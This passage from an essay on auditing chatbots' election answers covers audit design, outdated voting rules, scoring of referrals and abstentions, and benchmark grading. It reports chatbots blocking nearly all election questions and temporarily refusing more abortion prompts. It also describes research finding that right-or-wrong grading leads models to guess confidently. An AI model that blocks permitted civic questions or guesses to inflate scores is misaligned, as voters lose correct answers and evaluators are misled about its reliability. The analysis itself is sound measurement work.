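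Later evidence supports part of Meta's objection. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested the consumer versions of Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini on the 2024 European and US elections. They found signs that a separate layer on top of Copilot's language model blocked answers about elections, and Gemini's app blocked 98% of their election questions. In the workshop a few months earlier, the teams had rated more than 60% of Gemini's responses inaccurate. That figure could not show how often users of the Gemini app read false statements about voting, because the app rarely answered their questions about elections.

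The blocking also varied by language and declined over time. Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the questions three months later, the rate in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. Testing the app would have been more realistic than testing the developer interface, but the result might have been out of date by election day.

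Companies may also add election safeguards to their apps before their developer interfaces. In 2024 Anthropic told Proof News that it would start sending users with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide, but that the feature would not initially be available through the developer interface. An audit that used only that interface would have missed it.

Calling the 2024 audit "meaningless" still goes too far. Other companies build products on developer interfaces, and their users may get whatever the model produces. The audit is evidence about the models it tested and about what could reach voters where nobody has added a safeguard, but it doesn't give an error rate for Meta AI or the Gemini app.

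The same problem affects the ranking in ISD's 2026 audit. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of the six models, with web search on and a location in the right state. Meta offered no comparable access, so analysts typed the questions for Muse Spark into the Meta AI chatbot by hand. Muse Spark came last in both languages, but it was also the only model they tested in the form consumers use. Because they tested each model by only one route, their results can't separate the effects of model and route. Putting the same questions to the developer and consumer versions of a product in the same week would separate them.

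Many people also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues cite surveys in which about 10% of Americans said they get news from chatbots, while 60% said they read AI summaries of search results. Their audit covers chatbot models, so it provides little evidence about the summaries, which are the more common source of AI answers.

### Users with a history

Auditors usually ask each question in an empty conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Voters often ask in conversations that already contain other information. Many chatbots store facts about their users and bring them into new conversations, where those facts can affect the answer to the same question.

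Hagar (2026) measured one such effect in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. The experiment used TRACE, a software framework that lets a researcher change one part of an AI agent, such as its memory, while holding the rest fixed. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms. For each question, every model received the same ten articles as search results, one of which promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The models had either no memory of the user or a short one, such as a note that the user is a Republican or likes a certain publisher. With ten conditions and ten runs of each combination, there were 3,000 trials.

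A note that the user liked a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election made models cite the misleading article 6.3 percentage points more often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. A note that the user kept a houseplant, which Hagar included as a check, had no detectable effect.

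These results show that a test without memories can differ from what a particular voter sees. They don't show how much error rates would change, because Hagar recorded which sources the models cited, not whether the answers were right, and a model can cite a false article to rebut it. The questions were also about topics on which publishers disagree, such as fraud and who would win the Senate. A user's taste in newspapers may matter much less for a question about a registration deadline, where most citations go to government sites.

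Voters can also ask follow-up questions, which could change the results in either direction. Someone whose answer leaves out the deadline can ask for it, which would make omissions less harmful than a single-question test suggests. But a user who keeps pressing a false claim might persuade a chatbot to agree. For that reason, de la Fuente and colleagues call their encouraging findings, on rejecting false claims and citing good sources, a "best-case scenario". Their choice of states probably makes the error rate on voting questions higher than the national rate, while their use of single questions may make chatbots look too resistant to pressure. These biases affect different results, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

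### Whether accuracy is the right thing to measure

All of this assumes that a chatbot is reliable if its answers are accurate. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, use a broader definition. Their benchmark scores AI models' descriptions of parties' positions on three qualities: faithfulness (representing the evidence accurately), impartiality (not steering the reader) and epistemic calibration (sounding only as certain as the evidence allows).

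Peters and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then altered the passages in controlled ways. A panel of three smaller AI models judged the answers. With clear evidence about the German parties, the three tested models together scored 97%. Their score fell to 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague, and 80% when a second passage contradicted it. Adding irrelevant passages made almost no difference.

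When the relevant passage was missing, Claude and Qwen usually admitted that they had no evidence, but then often answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's 79%. An accuracy audit would count most of these answers as correct. Under their broader definition, Peters and colleagues count them as failures, because the model went beyond its evidence and parties change their positions after a model's training ends. A voter who wants to know where a party stands today has some reason to prefer this stricter standard.

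In Messick's terms, an audit of accuracy alone may underrepresent reliability. But a broader test adds more variation unrelated to reliability. The AI judges in Polistemics agreed least about whether an answer had toned down a party's language, and no humans checked their verdicts. All the criteria also carry the same weight, so a small unsupported detail can lower a score as much as an invented argument. The benchmark doesn't cover voting procedures, although similar situations arise there, such as contradictory evidence when a chatbot finds both an old and a new page about a deadline.

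Researchers have found a related gap between AI benchmark scores in general and the qualities they are supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how developers report a high score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. But a score can also be high because the model saw the problems in training, or low because the answer key is wrong. Studies Kearns reviews found that rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift results drastically.

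Kearns then compared three statistical models of what lies behind the scores on a large public leaderboard:

- **Latent factor models**, which psychologists use for human abilities, infer a few underlying capabilities from the pattern of scores. On the leaderboard, the main "capability" they found was largely a stand-in for the size of the language model.
- **Scaling-law models**, which computer scientists use to predict performance from size, ignored measurement error. Their capabilities were hard to interpret and fitted the particular benchmarks too closely.
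- **The structured capabilities model**, Kearns's own proposal, lets size influence capabilities and lets capabilities influence scores, with room for error in each score. It fitted the data better than the latent factor model for its complexity, and predicted results on unseen tests better than the scaling-law model.

Borsboom and colleagues warn that test scores can vary for a reason other than the attribute the test is named for. If an election auditor pools results from dozens of AI models to estimate their civic knowledge, the resulting scale might mostly rank the models by size or by how well they search the web. The auditor could check whether the scale predicts performance on new voting questions better than model size or a general benchmark does.

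### From an error rate to advice or regulation

Proof News concluded that the models it audited in 2024 were "not fit for voter use", although its questions were not a representative sample. The conclusion is defensible if it means the models often failed on basic questions in the places the experts knew. Good answers about other states don't help a Nevada voter who was given a false registration deadline. But the sample can't show that models would answer half of all voters' questions wrongly, and Proof News itself warned against using its figures to predict performance elsewhere.

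Advising voters to avoid chatbots also assumes that they would find more accurate answers elsewhere. Proof News and ISD tested only AI systems, so their audits don't show how often voters would get wrong answers from an ordinary search engine, or from the outdated official pages that cause errors in some of the chatbots.

Some decisions need less evidence than others. If an election office finds that a wrong answer came from an old PDF on its own website, it can take the PDF down without knowing any error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that officials look for such pages. They also urge developers to close the gap between English and Spanish. That gap was measured with matched questions in the same ten states, so the finding depends less on how typical those states are. A warning to every American voter is justified only if all four of Kane's inferences hold.

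Messick separates harm that comes from a faulty test from harm that comes from acting on a sound one. For example, an election office might tell Spanish speakers not to use chatbots because the chatbots scored lower in Spanish than in English. If poor translations of the test questions produced the gap, the warning would put people off a useful tool because of a measurement error. If the gap is real, the office still has to decide whether a warning helps people who may have few other sources in Spanish, and a better test cannot settle that.

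If a regulator fined companies for wrong answers about elections but not for missing ones, the cheapest response would be to block the subject, as Google did in Gemini. Stanusch and colleagues would accept that, since they consider strict and consistent blocking safer than blocking very little. But blocking would also deny voters the correct answers, which were the large majority in ISD's English test. Messick would count this side effect as evidence about whether the error rate is a valid basis for regulation, while Borsboom and colleagues would treat it as a policy question.

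## Separating outdated answers from hard questions

ISD's choice of states probably raised the error rate it found, but the reason is harder to establish. A chatbot may give a rule that was right last year, or it may get exceptions wrong that it would also have gotten wrong last year. Fresher sources would fix an outdated answer but do little for a chatbot that can't follow the exceptions. The recency effect is the extra errors caused by a recent rule change rather than by the question's difficulty. An auditor can measure it only with questions written for that purpose.

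### How an answer becomes outdated

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, the training cutoff. If a legislature moves a deadline after that date, the training text contains only the old deadline. A chatbot can find the new one through web search, but it may not search, or it may retrieve a page that still lists the old deadline. It may also find the new deadline and still answer with the old one from its training.

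An auditor can often tell whether an error comes from outdated information or a hard question by asking each question with search on and with search off, and saving the pages the chatbot retrieves.

| What the auditor observes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Wrong with search off, right with search on | The training data end before the change, and search makes up for it |
| Wrong with search on, but the chatbot ran no search | The chatbot relied on its training |
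| Wrong, and the retrieved page gives the old rule | The source is out of date or incomplete |
| Wrong, although the retrieved page gives the new rule | The chatbot preferred what it had learned, or misread the page |

A chatbot with search turned on can still answer without searching. ISD had search on for every question, yet some answers cited no sources. Those answers were of low quality, but this doesn't show how much search helps, because the models determined when to search and may have skipped it on particular kinds of question. Turning search off for every question removes that selection.

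De la Fuente and colleagues write that many of the errors they found trace back to specific, correctable sources. They don't say how many, so readers can't divide ISD's outdated answers among the four rows. Some of those answers didn't involve a new law. DeepSeek gave dates from the 2024 elections 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses. Election dates change every cycle, so a chatbot that uses the wrong year will get them wrong even in a state that hasn't changed its election rules.

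### Arizona, Pennsylvania and Minnesota

Each of ISD's voter questions received 12 responses across the two languages. For four of the questions, seven to nine of the 12 responses were outdated or inaccurate. Three of those four questions involved a rule that had changed.

In Arizona, county officials compare the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with the one on file, and contact the voter if the two don't match. In February 2024 the legislature cut the time voters have to fix the problem after a federal election from five business days to five calendar days. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2785 for SB 1733* (2024), the shorter period applies only to elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026. For the election of Tuesday 3 November 2026, the change moved the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. The ACLU of Arizona's *Voting Rights and Elections* lists the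 new date. Every model except Gemini gave the old period. A voter who relied on it could have arrived two days late, and their ballot would not have been counted.

These models may have read an official page correctly and still been wrong. The statute on the Arizona Legislature's website, *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system*, gives the fifth business day as the deadline. The page is undated, but it includes an identification option that the 2024 law created, so it isn't left over from before 2024. The legislature passed the shorter deadline as session law, which is binding but doesn't become part of the permanent code. A chatbot therefore has to find a second document to learn that the statute's deadline doesn't apply in 2026.

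The state also moved its 2026 primary from 4 August to 21 July. The governor signed that law in February 2026, four months before ISD's test, whereas the signature deadline had changed 28 months before it. De la Fuente and colleagues name only Muse Spark as giving the old primary date, while five models got the signature deadline wrong. If recency alone caused the errors, the primary date should have produced more of them.

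The primary date is a single fact without exceptions, and official notices such as Mohave County's *Arizona Has a New 2026 Primary Election Date* (2026) put it in the headline. The deadline for fixing a ballot signature depends on the year, whether the ballot includes a federal office, and whether the signature is mismatched or missing. Under the statute, a voter who forgot to sign has only until 7 p.m. on election day.

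Even current news coverage can mislead a chatbot. Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026) opens with an update that the governor has signed the bill, but the photo caption just above it still describes lawmakers as considering the move.

The same law lengthens the signature period again. Votebeat reports that voters will have five business days starting in 2027, and the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2022* gives seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office. After a Tuesday election, both periods normally end on the following Tuesday. A chatbot that never learned of the 2024 change would give the correct deadline again in November 2028, and an auditor who repeated the question would record an improvement even though the chatbot had learned nothing.

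For Pennsylvania, ISD asked the models whether a voter who makes a mistake on a mail ballot will be notified and can fix it. In at least one language, every model wrongly stated that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the outer envelope was missing or incorrect. A federal appeals court had ruled out such rejections in August 2025, ten months before the test. This rule is also conditional, because a wrong date alone can't disqualify a ballot but another defect still can.

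ISD's set also contained a direct question about forgetting to date a Pennsylvania ballot. That question isn't among the four with the most errors, so it presumably drew fewer. The broader question probably drew more because it left the models to work out which mistakes matter. The age of the ruling can't explain the difference, since both questions depend on the same ruling.

ISD asked chatbots which documents a Minnesota voter needs when applying for an absentee ballot. They often added that the voter's witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any US citizen aged 18 or over can be a witness. The question hadn't mentioned witnesses, so a shorter answer might have avoided the error even if the chatbot's information was outdated. The mistake is also less dangerous than Arizona's, because a voter who believes it would look for a better-qualified witness than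 the law requires.

The fourth question, from Ohio, asked whether someone who missed the deadline for updating an address can still vote. Models oversimplified the rules about which polling place to use and what happens to a provisional ballot cast at the wrong one. De la Fuente and colleagues don't connect the errors on this question to any particular change. Seven of the 12 responses were outdated or inaccurate, the same number as in Arizona and Minnesota, so a complicated rule can produce as many errors as one that has changed.

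The three questions about changed rules had an error rate of 64%, or 23 of 36 responses, if Pennsylvania's was the one with nine errors. The rate across the whole test, in both languages, was 15%. ISD singled these questions out for their errors, and all three rules have conditions attached, so the difference doesn't show how much a recent rule change raises the error rate. Errors on these questions also make up only about 9% of all the outdated and inaccurate responses, so fixing them would barely change the headline figure.

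### Matched pairs

To separate recency from difficulty, an auditor can write questions in pairs that have the same form and a similar number of conditions, but where only one question concerns a rule that changed. In Arizona, for example, the auditor could ask how long a voter has to fix a mismatched signature after the November 2026 election, then ask the same about a city election with no federal office on the ballot. The 2024 law did not change the statutory deadline for the city election, which is three business days.

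The two questions aren't perfectly matched. Fewer websites discuss city elections, so the second question might be harder regardless of the rule change. Using many pairs helps, as does taking some of the unchanged rules from other states. The best check is to ask both questions before and after the new rule takes effect. If the gap in accuracy was already there, the change didn't cause it.

The auditor asks every question with search on and with search off, and extends the basic difficulty model with three terms:

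log odds of a correct answer = θ − b − r + s + i

As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The recency effect, r, applies only when the rule has changed, and the search effect, s, applies only when search is on. The interaction, i, applies when both are true and shows whether search helps more with changed rules than with unchanged ones.

Suppose that a chatbot gets these invented results:

| | Search off | Search on |
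|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rule | 80% correct (odds of 4) | 90% correct (odds of 9) |
| Changed rule | 40% correct (odds of 2/3) | 75% correct (odds of 3) |

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives each term in turn:

- θ − b = ln 4 = 1.39
- s = ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81
- r = ln 4 − ln(2/3) = 1.79
- i = ln 3 − (1.39 − 1.79 + 0.81) = 0.69

Without search, a rule change divides the odds of a correct answer by six, since exp(1.79) is about 6. With search, the recency effect shrinks to 1.79 − 0.69 = 1.10, which divides the odds by three. Search narrows the accuracy gap between unchanged and changed rules from 40 percentage points to 15. If search had improved the odds equally for both kinds of rule, the interaction would have been zero and the chatbot would have answered only 60% of the changed-rule questions correctly with search on.

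The interaction can also be negative. If search often returned pages like Arizona's statute, accuracy on changed rules might rise only from 40% to 50%. Search would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on changed rules and by 2.25 on unchanged ones, so i would be −0.41. That result would give a developer more reason to improve the sources than to make the chatbot search more often.

An audit that asked only about changed rules, with search on, would give this chatbot an error rate of 25%. It would give the same rate to a chatbot that also got 25% of the unchanged-rule questions wrong, though that chatbot would have no recency effect with search on and its problem would be following complicated rules. To distinguish the two, the audit would also need the unchanged-rule question from each pair.

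Voters mostly use chatbots that can search, so results with search off are for diagnosis and don't belong in the headline error rate. With real data, an auditor would use logistic regression to estimate the terms, with a separate difficulty for each pair.

### The limits of testing on one day

The model above treats a rule as either changed or unchanged, but a change from last month may cause more trouble than one from two years ago. Time can matter in two ways. The longer after the training cutoff a change comes, the less likely the model is to have read about it beforehand, for instance in reports on a pending bill. The longer before the test it comes, the more time websites have had to catch up. The two periods are linked:

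time from cutoff to test = time from cutoff to rule change + time from rule change to test

Suppose a model has a training cutoff in August 2025 and an auditor tests it in June 2026, ten months later. If the timing of a change is measured from the cutoff, a negative number means the change came before the cutoff.

| Change | Months from cutoff to change | Months from change to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
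| Arizona signature deadline, February 2024 | −18 | 28 | 10 |
| Pennsylvania ruling, August 2025 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Arizona primary date, February 2026 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The total is the same in every row because the model and the test date are the same. A change that happened a month later after the cutoff had also been on the web for a month less by the test date. If errors rise steadily with later changes, the auditor can't tell whether the model's training or the state of the web is responsible, however many questions the test contains. Demographers face the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, year of birth and calendar year.

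Testing with search off solves part of this problem because the chatbot reads no web pages, so its answers can't depend on how long websites have had to update. With search on, the auditor needs to test models with different cutoffs or test on several dates to separate the two periods. Models also differ in ability, but the auditor can measure that difference with the questions about unchanged rules. Testing on several dates works only if the company doesn't replace the model between tests.

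### What States United's two rounds can show

Between States United's two rounds, a few months apart, Google AI's error rate fell from 6.9% (about 15 errors in 216 responses) to zero, and ChatGPT's fell from 8.2% (about 23 in 281) to zero.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in ChatGPT's error rate. If the true rate had stayed at 8.2% and errors were independent, the probability of no errors in about 160 responses would be roughly one in a million. But the questions also changed, because the second round dropped North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin and kept Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. If the first-round responses were spread evenly over the six states, an error rate of about 15% in the three dropped states and none in the others would produce the first-round totals, and dropping those states would bring the rate to zero without any improvement in ChatGPT.

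That is an extreme case, and some improvement is more plausible. States United could check for improvement with data it already has. Both rounds asked how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is, which gives nine possible anchor items across three states. Comparing the error rates on those nine items in each round would measure progress much better than comparing the two totals.

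One of the nine needs special care because Arizona moved its primary during the second round, so 4 August was correct in January but wrong by late February. States United doesn't explain how it scored answers to that question before and after the change.

Google AI switched unevenly from written summaries to lists of links partway through the second round. In late January, its summaries averaged about 225 words. From about 2 February, it answered many election questions with a list of links and only nine words of text. Summaries returned on some later dates, including 10 to 12 February, then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries. A single error rate for "Google AI" in that round therefore covers at least two versions of the product.

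In early 2026, States United found no false statements from either product on a set of mostly basic questions about three states. It had found some a few months earlier, but on a different set of questions, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in false statements came from better systems.

### Asking the same questions every day

Asking the same questions repeatedly removes this ambiguity. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. All the models date from before July 2024, so their answers don't describe current chatbots, but the method still applies.

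The design resembles the matched pairs. Some questions had answers that shouldn't change during the campaign, such as the date of the election, while others had answers that depended on events. Eight models had no web access and four could search the web. If a model without web access changes its answer to a question about a stable fact, the news can't be the cause.

Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it was from the model's average answer to the same question. They didn't mark the answers right or wrong. On three dates, 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, some models' answers shifted abruptly and stayed different. The only shift with a known cause came in early October, when OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind its developer interface. The 3 September shift affected several Claude and GPT models.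 It was clear in answers to questions about predictions and exit polls, but not in answers about the election process, the topic closest to a voter's practical questions.

A model's wording can change without its answers becoming more accurate. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one question by saying that Kamala Harris wasn't the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, it typically said that Harris and Donald Trump had not been confirmed as the nominees. Both answers were outdated, because the Democrats had nominated Harris on 5 August.

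Some changes in the results came from the study itself. Cen and colleagues cut off every response after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and many of the models with search used those tokens to restate the question, which made their answers look more alike than they were. A rise in unfinished answers may also explain one of GPT-4o's apparent shifts. The question list became outdated too, because Joe Biden left the race two days before the study period began. Cen and colleagues added Harris but kept the Biden questions so the series would stay comparable.

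### The case for continuous monitoring

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that one-off audits are no longer enough. Companies don't always announce changes to their chatbots, and researchers can't go back and test what a chatbot would have answered last month. Their own project, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion than usual, then returned to its normal rate a week later. Researchers who audited GPT-5 only that week would have reported the higher rate as its usual behaviour. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such patterns don't prove what caused the change.

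The main objection to weekly testing is cost. Metaxa and Engler found that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 runs of each prompt. ISD's voter questions make 300 prompts in two languages, and its average cost per response was 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents for DeepSeek. At 20 runs per prompt, each weekly round would cost about $1,050 for GPT-5.5 and $100 for DeepSeek. Scoring would be a larger burden, because six chatbots would produce 36,000 responses a week, and ISD's seven analysts coded only 1,800 in their whole study.

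Most election auditors therefore can't realistically monitor everything, but they don't need to. A few dozen matched pairs, run weekly, would show when a chatbot's answers change and whether they reflect a new rule. A full audit could follow shortly before the election. Auditors would still need to score each week's answers against the rules in force that week, or a chatbot that correctly switched to Arizona's new primary date would appear to get worse.

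### OpenAI's voting information in October 2026

Changes to ChatGPT can quickly make an audit out of date. A 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information from Democracy Works, a non-partisan organisation, was live in ChatGPT for US users in all languages. The information covers registration, deadlines and voting locations. Democracy Works compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes, so this information could correct outdated answers whether they came from old training data, an old web page or ChatGPT not searching the web.

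ISD had tested GPT-5.5 four months earlier through a developer interface, so its results don't describe what ChatGPT users saw in the last two weeks before the election. The new information also came too late for some users, because OpenAI announced it 15 days after Arizona's registration deadline, when early voting there had already begun.

OpenAI gives no error rates from before or after the launch, and it doesn't say whether the information covers details such as Arizona's signature deadline. An auditor could have measured the effect by testing ChatGPT and the developer interface on the same matched pairs before and after the launch. If accuracy on changed rules had risen in ChatGPT but not through the developer interface, the new information would be the likely cause.

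## Refusals, referrals and confidence

At the start of 2026, before OpenAI added voting information, including polling places, to ChatGPT that October, ChatGPT usually responded to a question about the nearest polling place by mentioning a state election website. A response that only does this names neither the right polling place nor a wrong one. An auditor can count it as correct, count it as wrong or leave it out, and each choice gives a different error rate.

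### Four outcomes

An abstention is a response that doesn't answer the question, whether it refuses, says it doesn't know or only refers the user elsewhere. Some abstentions help the voter and others don't, so an auditor needs four outcomes. For a voter who gives an address and asks where to vote, they look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Names the polling place for that address |
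| Wrong | Names a polling place in another precinct |
| Useful referral | Links to the state's polling-place lookup and explains what to enter |
| Unhelpful refusal | Says it can't discuss elections |

A referral is useful if the link works and leads to an official page that answers the question asked. A link to a state government's home page usually wouldn't qualify.

Many responses both answer the question and refer the voter to another source. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline and links to the election office, the outcome is still wrong, because a voter who believes the deadline has no reason to follow the link. An auditor should therefore record links separately from the outcome. Claude, for example, shows a banner for the TurboVote guide next to its responses about elections. States United recommends such banners because they don't depend on the generated text being right. But since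 the banner appears whether or not the text is right, an auditor who counted it as a useful referral would give Claude credit for every such response.

Two figures summarise the outcomes. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it chose to answer. Suppose that two systems take the same test of 100 questions:

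| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 66 |
| Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Referred elsewhere | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy (correct out of 100) | 80% | 66% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Selective error rate | 20% | 5.7% |

A does much better than B on accuracy but much worse on selective error rate, because accuracy counts B's 30 referrals as wrong answers and the selective error rate leaves them out. An auditor could also divide the wrong answers by all 100 questions, which gives 20% for A and 4% for B but counts the referrals as right answers.

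### The cost of a wrong answer

To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Give a system one point for each correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and take away k points for each wrong answer. A then scores 80 − 20k and B scores 66 − 4k. B is ahead when

66 − 4k > 80 − 20k

which simplifies to 16k > 14, or k > 0.875. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good should therefore prefer B. For a registration deadline, k should probably be well above one, since a wrong date can cost someone their vote and a referral costs them a few minutes.

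The penalty also determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). This is more than the zero it gets for abstaining when

p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering improves the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

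A gave 30 more answers than B, with 14 more right and 16 more wrong. If both systems gave the same answers to the 70 questions B attempted, A was right on 14 of the other 30, or 46.7%, which is the threshold at k = 0.875. Answering those 30 questions was worthwhile only if the penalty was low enough to put the threshold below 46.7%.

This scoring gives zero points to both a useful referral and an unhelpful refusal. If a useful referral earns r points instead, answering has a higher expected score only when p > (k + r)/(1 + k). With k = 1 and r = 0.25, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. If all 30 of B's referrals were useful and earned half a point each, B would have 81 points before any penalty and would beat A even if wrong answers weren't penalized.

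A very high penalty favours a system that never answers. Such a system scores zero, which beats A once k exceeds 4 and B once k exceeds 16.5. People will disagree about k, but if an auditor publishes the four counts, readers can apply their own value.

### Referral rates and lists of links

States United asked "Where is my closest polling location in [state]?" without giving an address. No chatbot can answer that from the state alone, so States United considers a referral to the state's lookup tool the only responsible response. Google AI's written summaries mentioned a state election site in 100% of polling-place responses and 50% of the others, while ChatGPT mentioned one in 88.2% and 33.6%, respectively.

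The 88.2% is a good result for a question that nobody could answer as asked, although the remaining responses are a concern. The 33.6% is harder to judge, since a voter who receives the correct registration deadline doesn't strictly need a link. States United argues that voters should get one anyway, because the office that sets the deadline is the first to publish any change to it.

Some questions about polling places don't call for a referral. De la Fuente and colleagues asked where a voter should vote in Oriental, a town in Pamlico County, North Carolina, and in Harris County, Texas. No single polling place serves all of Harris County, which includes Houston, but a small town may have only one. A referral that is right for Harris County could be needlessly unhelpful for Oriental.

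Partway through States United's second round, Google AI replaced many of its summaries with lists of links, which are a harder case. All 79 responses that States United collected through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing were lists of links, as were some from private browsing sessions. At least 79 of the round's 402 responses therefore contained no prose that could be wrong, so coverage was at most about 80% overall and two-thirds for Google AI.

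The round's error rate is 0% with or without the lists, because none of the 323 remaining responses contained an error. But a company can lower its error rate by replacing summaries with links, without making its system more accurate. If Google had already replaced every summary with links in autumn 2025, its error rate in the first round would have been 0% instead of 6.9%.

Whether the lists count as useful referrals depends on the definition. They had an average of 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 for the summaries, and those from the election-skeptic account included an average of 1.9 links to state government sites. But States United gave the lists a referral rate of 0% because they had no text recommending an official site. With about ten links to choose from, a voter could find the right page by looking for an official address, but some voters may not know to do that. An auditor could score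 the lists by asking people to use them to find a deadline.

### The Washington Post's voter guides

In October 2026, the Washington Post tested chatbots by asking them to write voter guides, and examined about 3,000 of them. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, gives two of the Post's figures, 48% and 22%, both about congressional districts. A midterm guide should cover the voter's House race, so the chatbot has to work out which district the voter's address is in.

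The chatbots failed to find a district 48% of the time, which is a rate of missing answers, although the line under Wilkins's headline calls it an error rate. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. In the terms used here, coverage was 52% and the selective error rate was 22%. The shares of all guides follow from these:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of guides |
|---|---|---|
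| No district found | 100% − 52% | 48% |
| Wrong district | 52% × 0.22 | 11% |
| Right district | 52% × 0.78 | 41% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that chatbots named the wrong district in 11% of guides, or that 59% of guides didn't name the right one. For a voter whose guide names a district, the relevant figure is the share of such guides that named the wrong one, which was 22%.

The penalty formula shows whether the chatbots should have named districts at all. When they did, they were right 78% of the time, and k/(1 + k) reaches 78% when k is about 3.5. Anyone who would set the penalty k higher than that for a wrong district should prefer a chatbot that never names one. The harm is limited, because a voter with the wrong district may spend an evening reading about candidates who aren't on their ballot, but the polling place will still give them the right ballot. A wrong registration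 deadline deserves a higher k.

What the 48% means for voters depends on what the guides offered instead. Every residential address is in one congressional district, which public lookup tools can find, so a chatbot with the right tool should answer this question. A guide that linked to such a tool would have given a useful referral. One that left out the House race without saying so could do more harm than a refusal, because the voter might not notice. Wilkins's summary doesn't distinguish guides that linked to a tool from guides that left out the race without saying so.

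### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. The penalty k for a wrong answer is then zero, so a system raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the system believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests produces models that guess.

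OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers about the same research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate by two percentage points but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, the newer model scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. Still, 54% of the answers the newer model attempted were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini, so it should have abstained more often.

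Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt. The prompt would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and state that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for k. (For a target of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the prompt states the penalty, one model can be the best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Otherwise, a model that suits a low penalty will usually do badly under a high one.

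Stating the scoring rule also changes which methods improve scores. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes an experiment with four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the experimenters replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers. The method raised the models' net scores when the prompt explained that abstaining earned partial credit, but lowered them when it didn't.

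Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail to find a clear answer, perhaps especially for local facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A precinct's polling place may also appear on only one web page, and a chatbot that doesn't find that page has little other information to use.

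An election audit that counts referrals as wrong answers creates the same incentive, because the easiest way for developers to improve their results would be to have the system name a polling place every time. Adding a stated penalty for wrong guesses to each question would remove the incentive, but voters don't attach scoring rules to their questions. An auditor should therefore score responses to the plain question and use the version with a penalty only to test whether a system can identify its doubtful answers.

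### Two definitions of a hallucination rate

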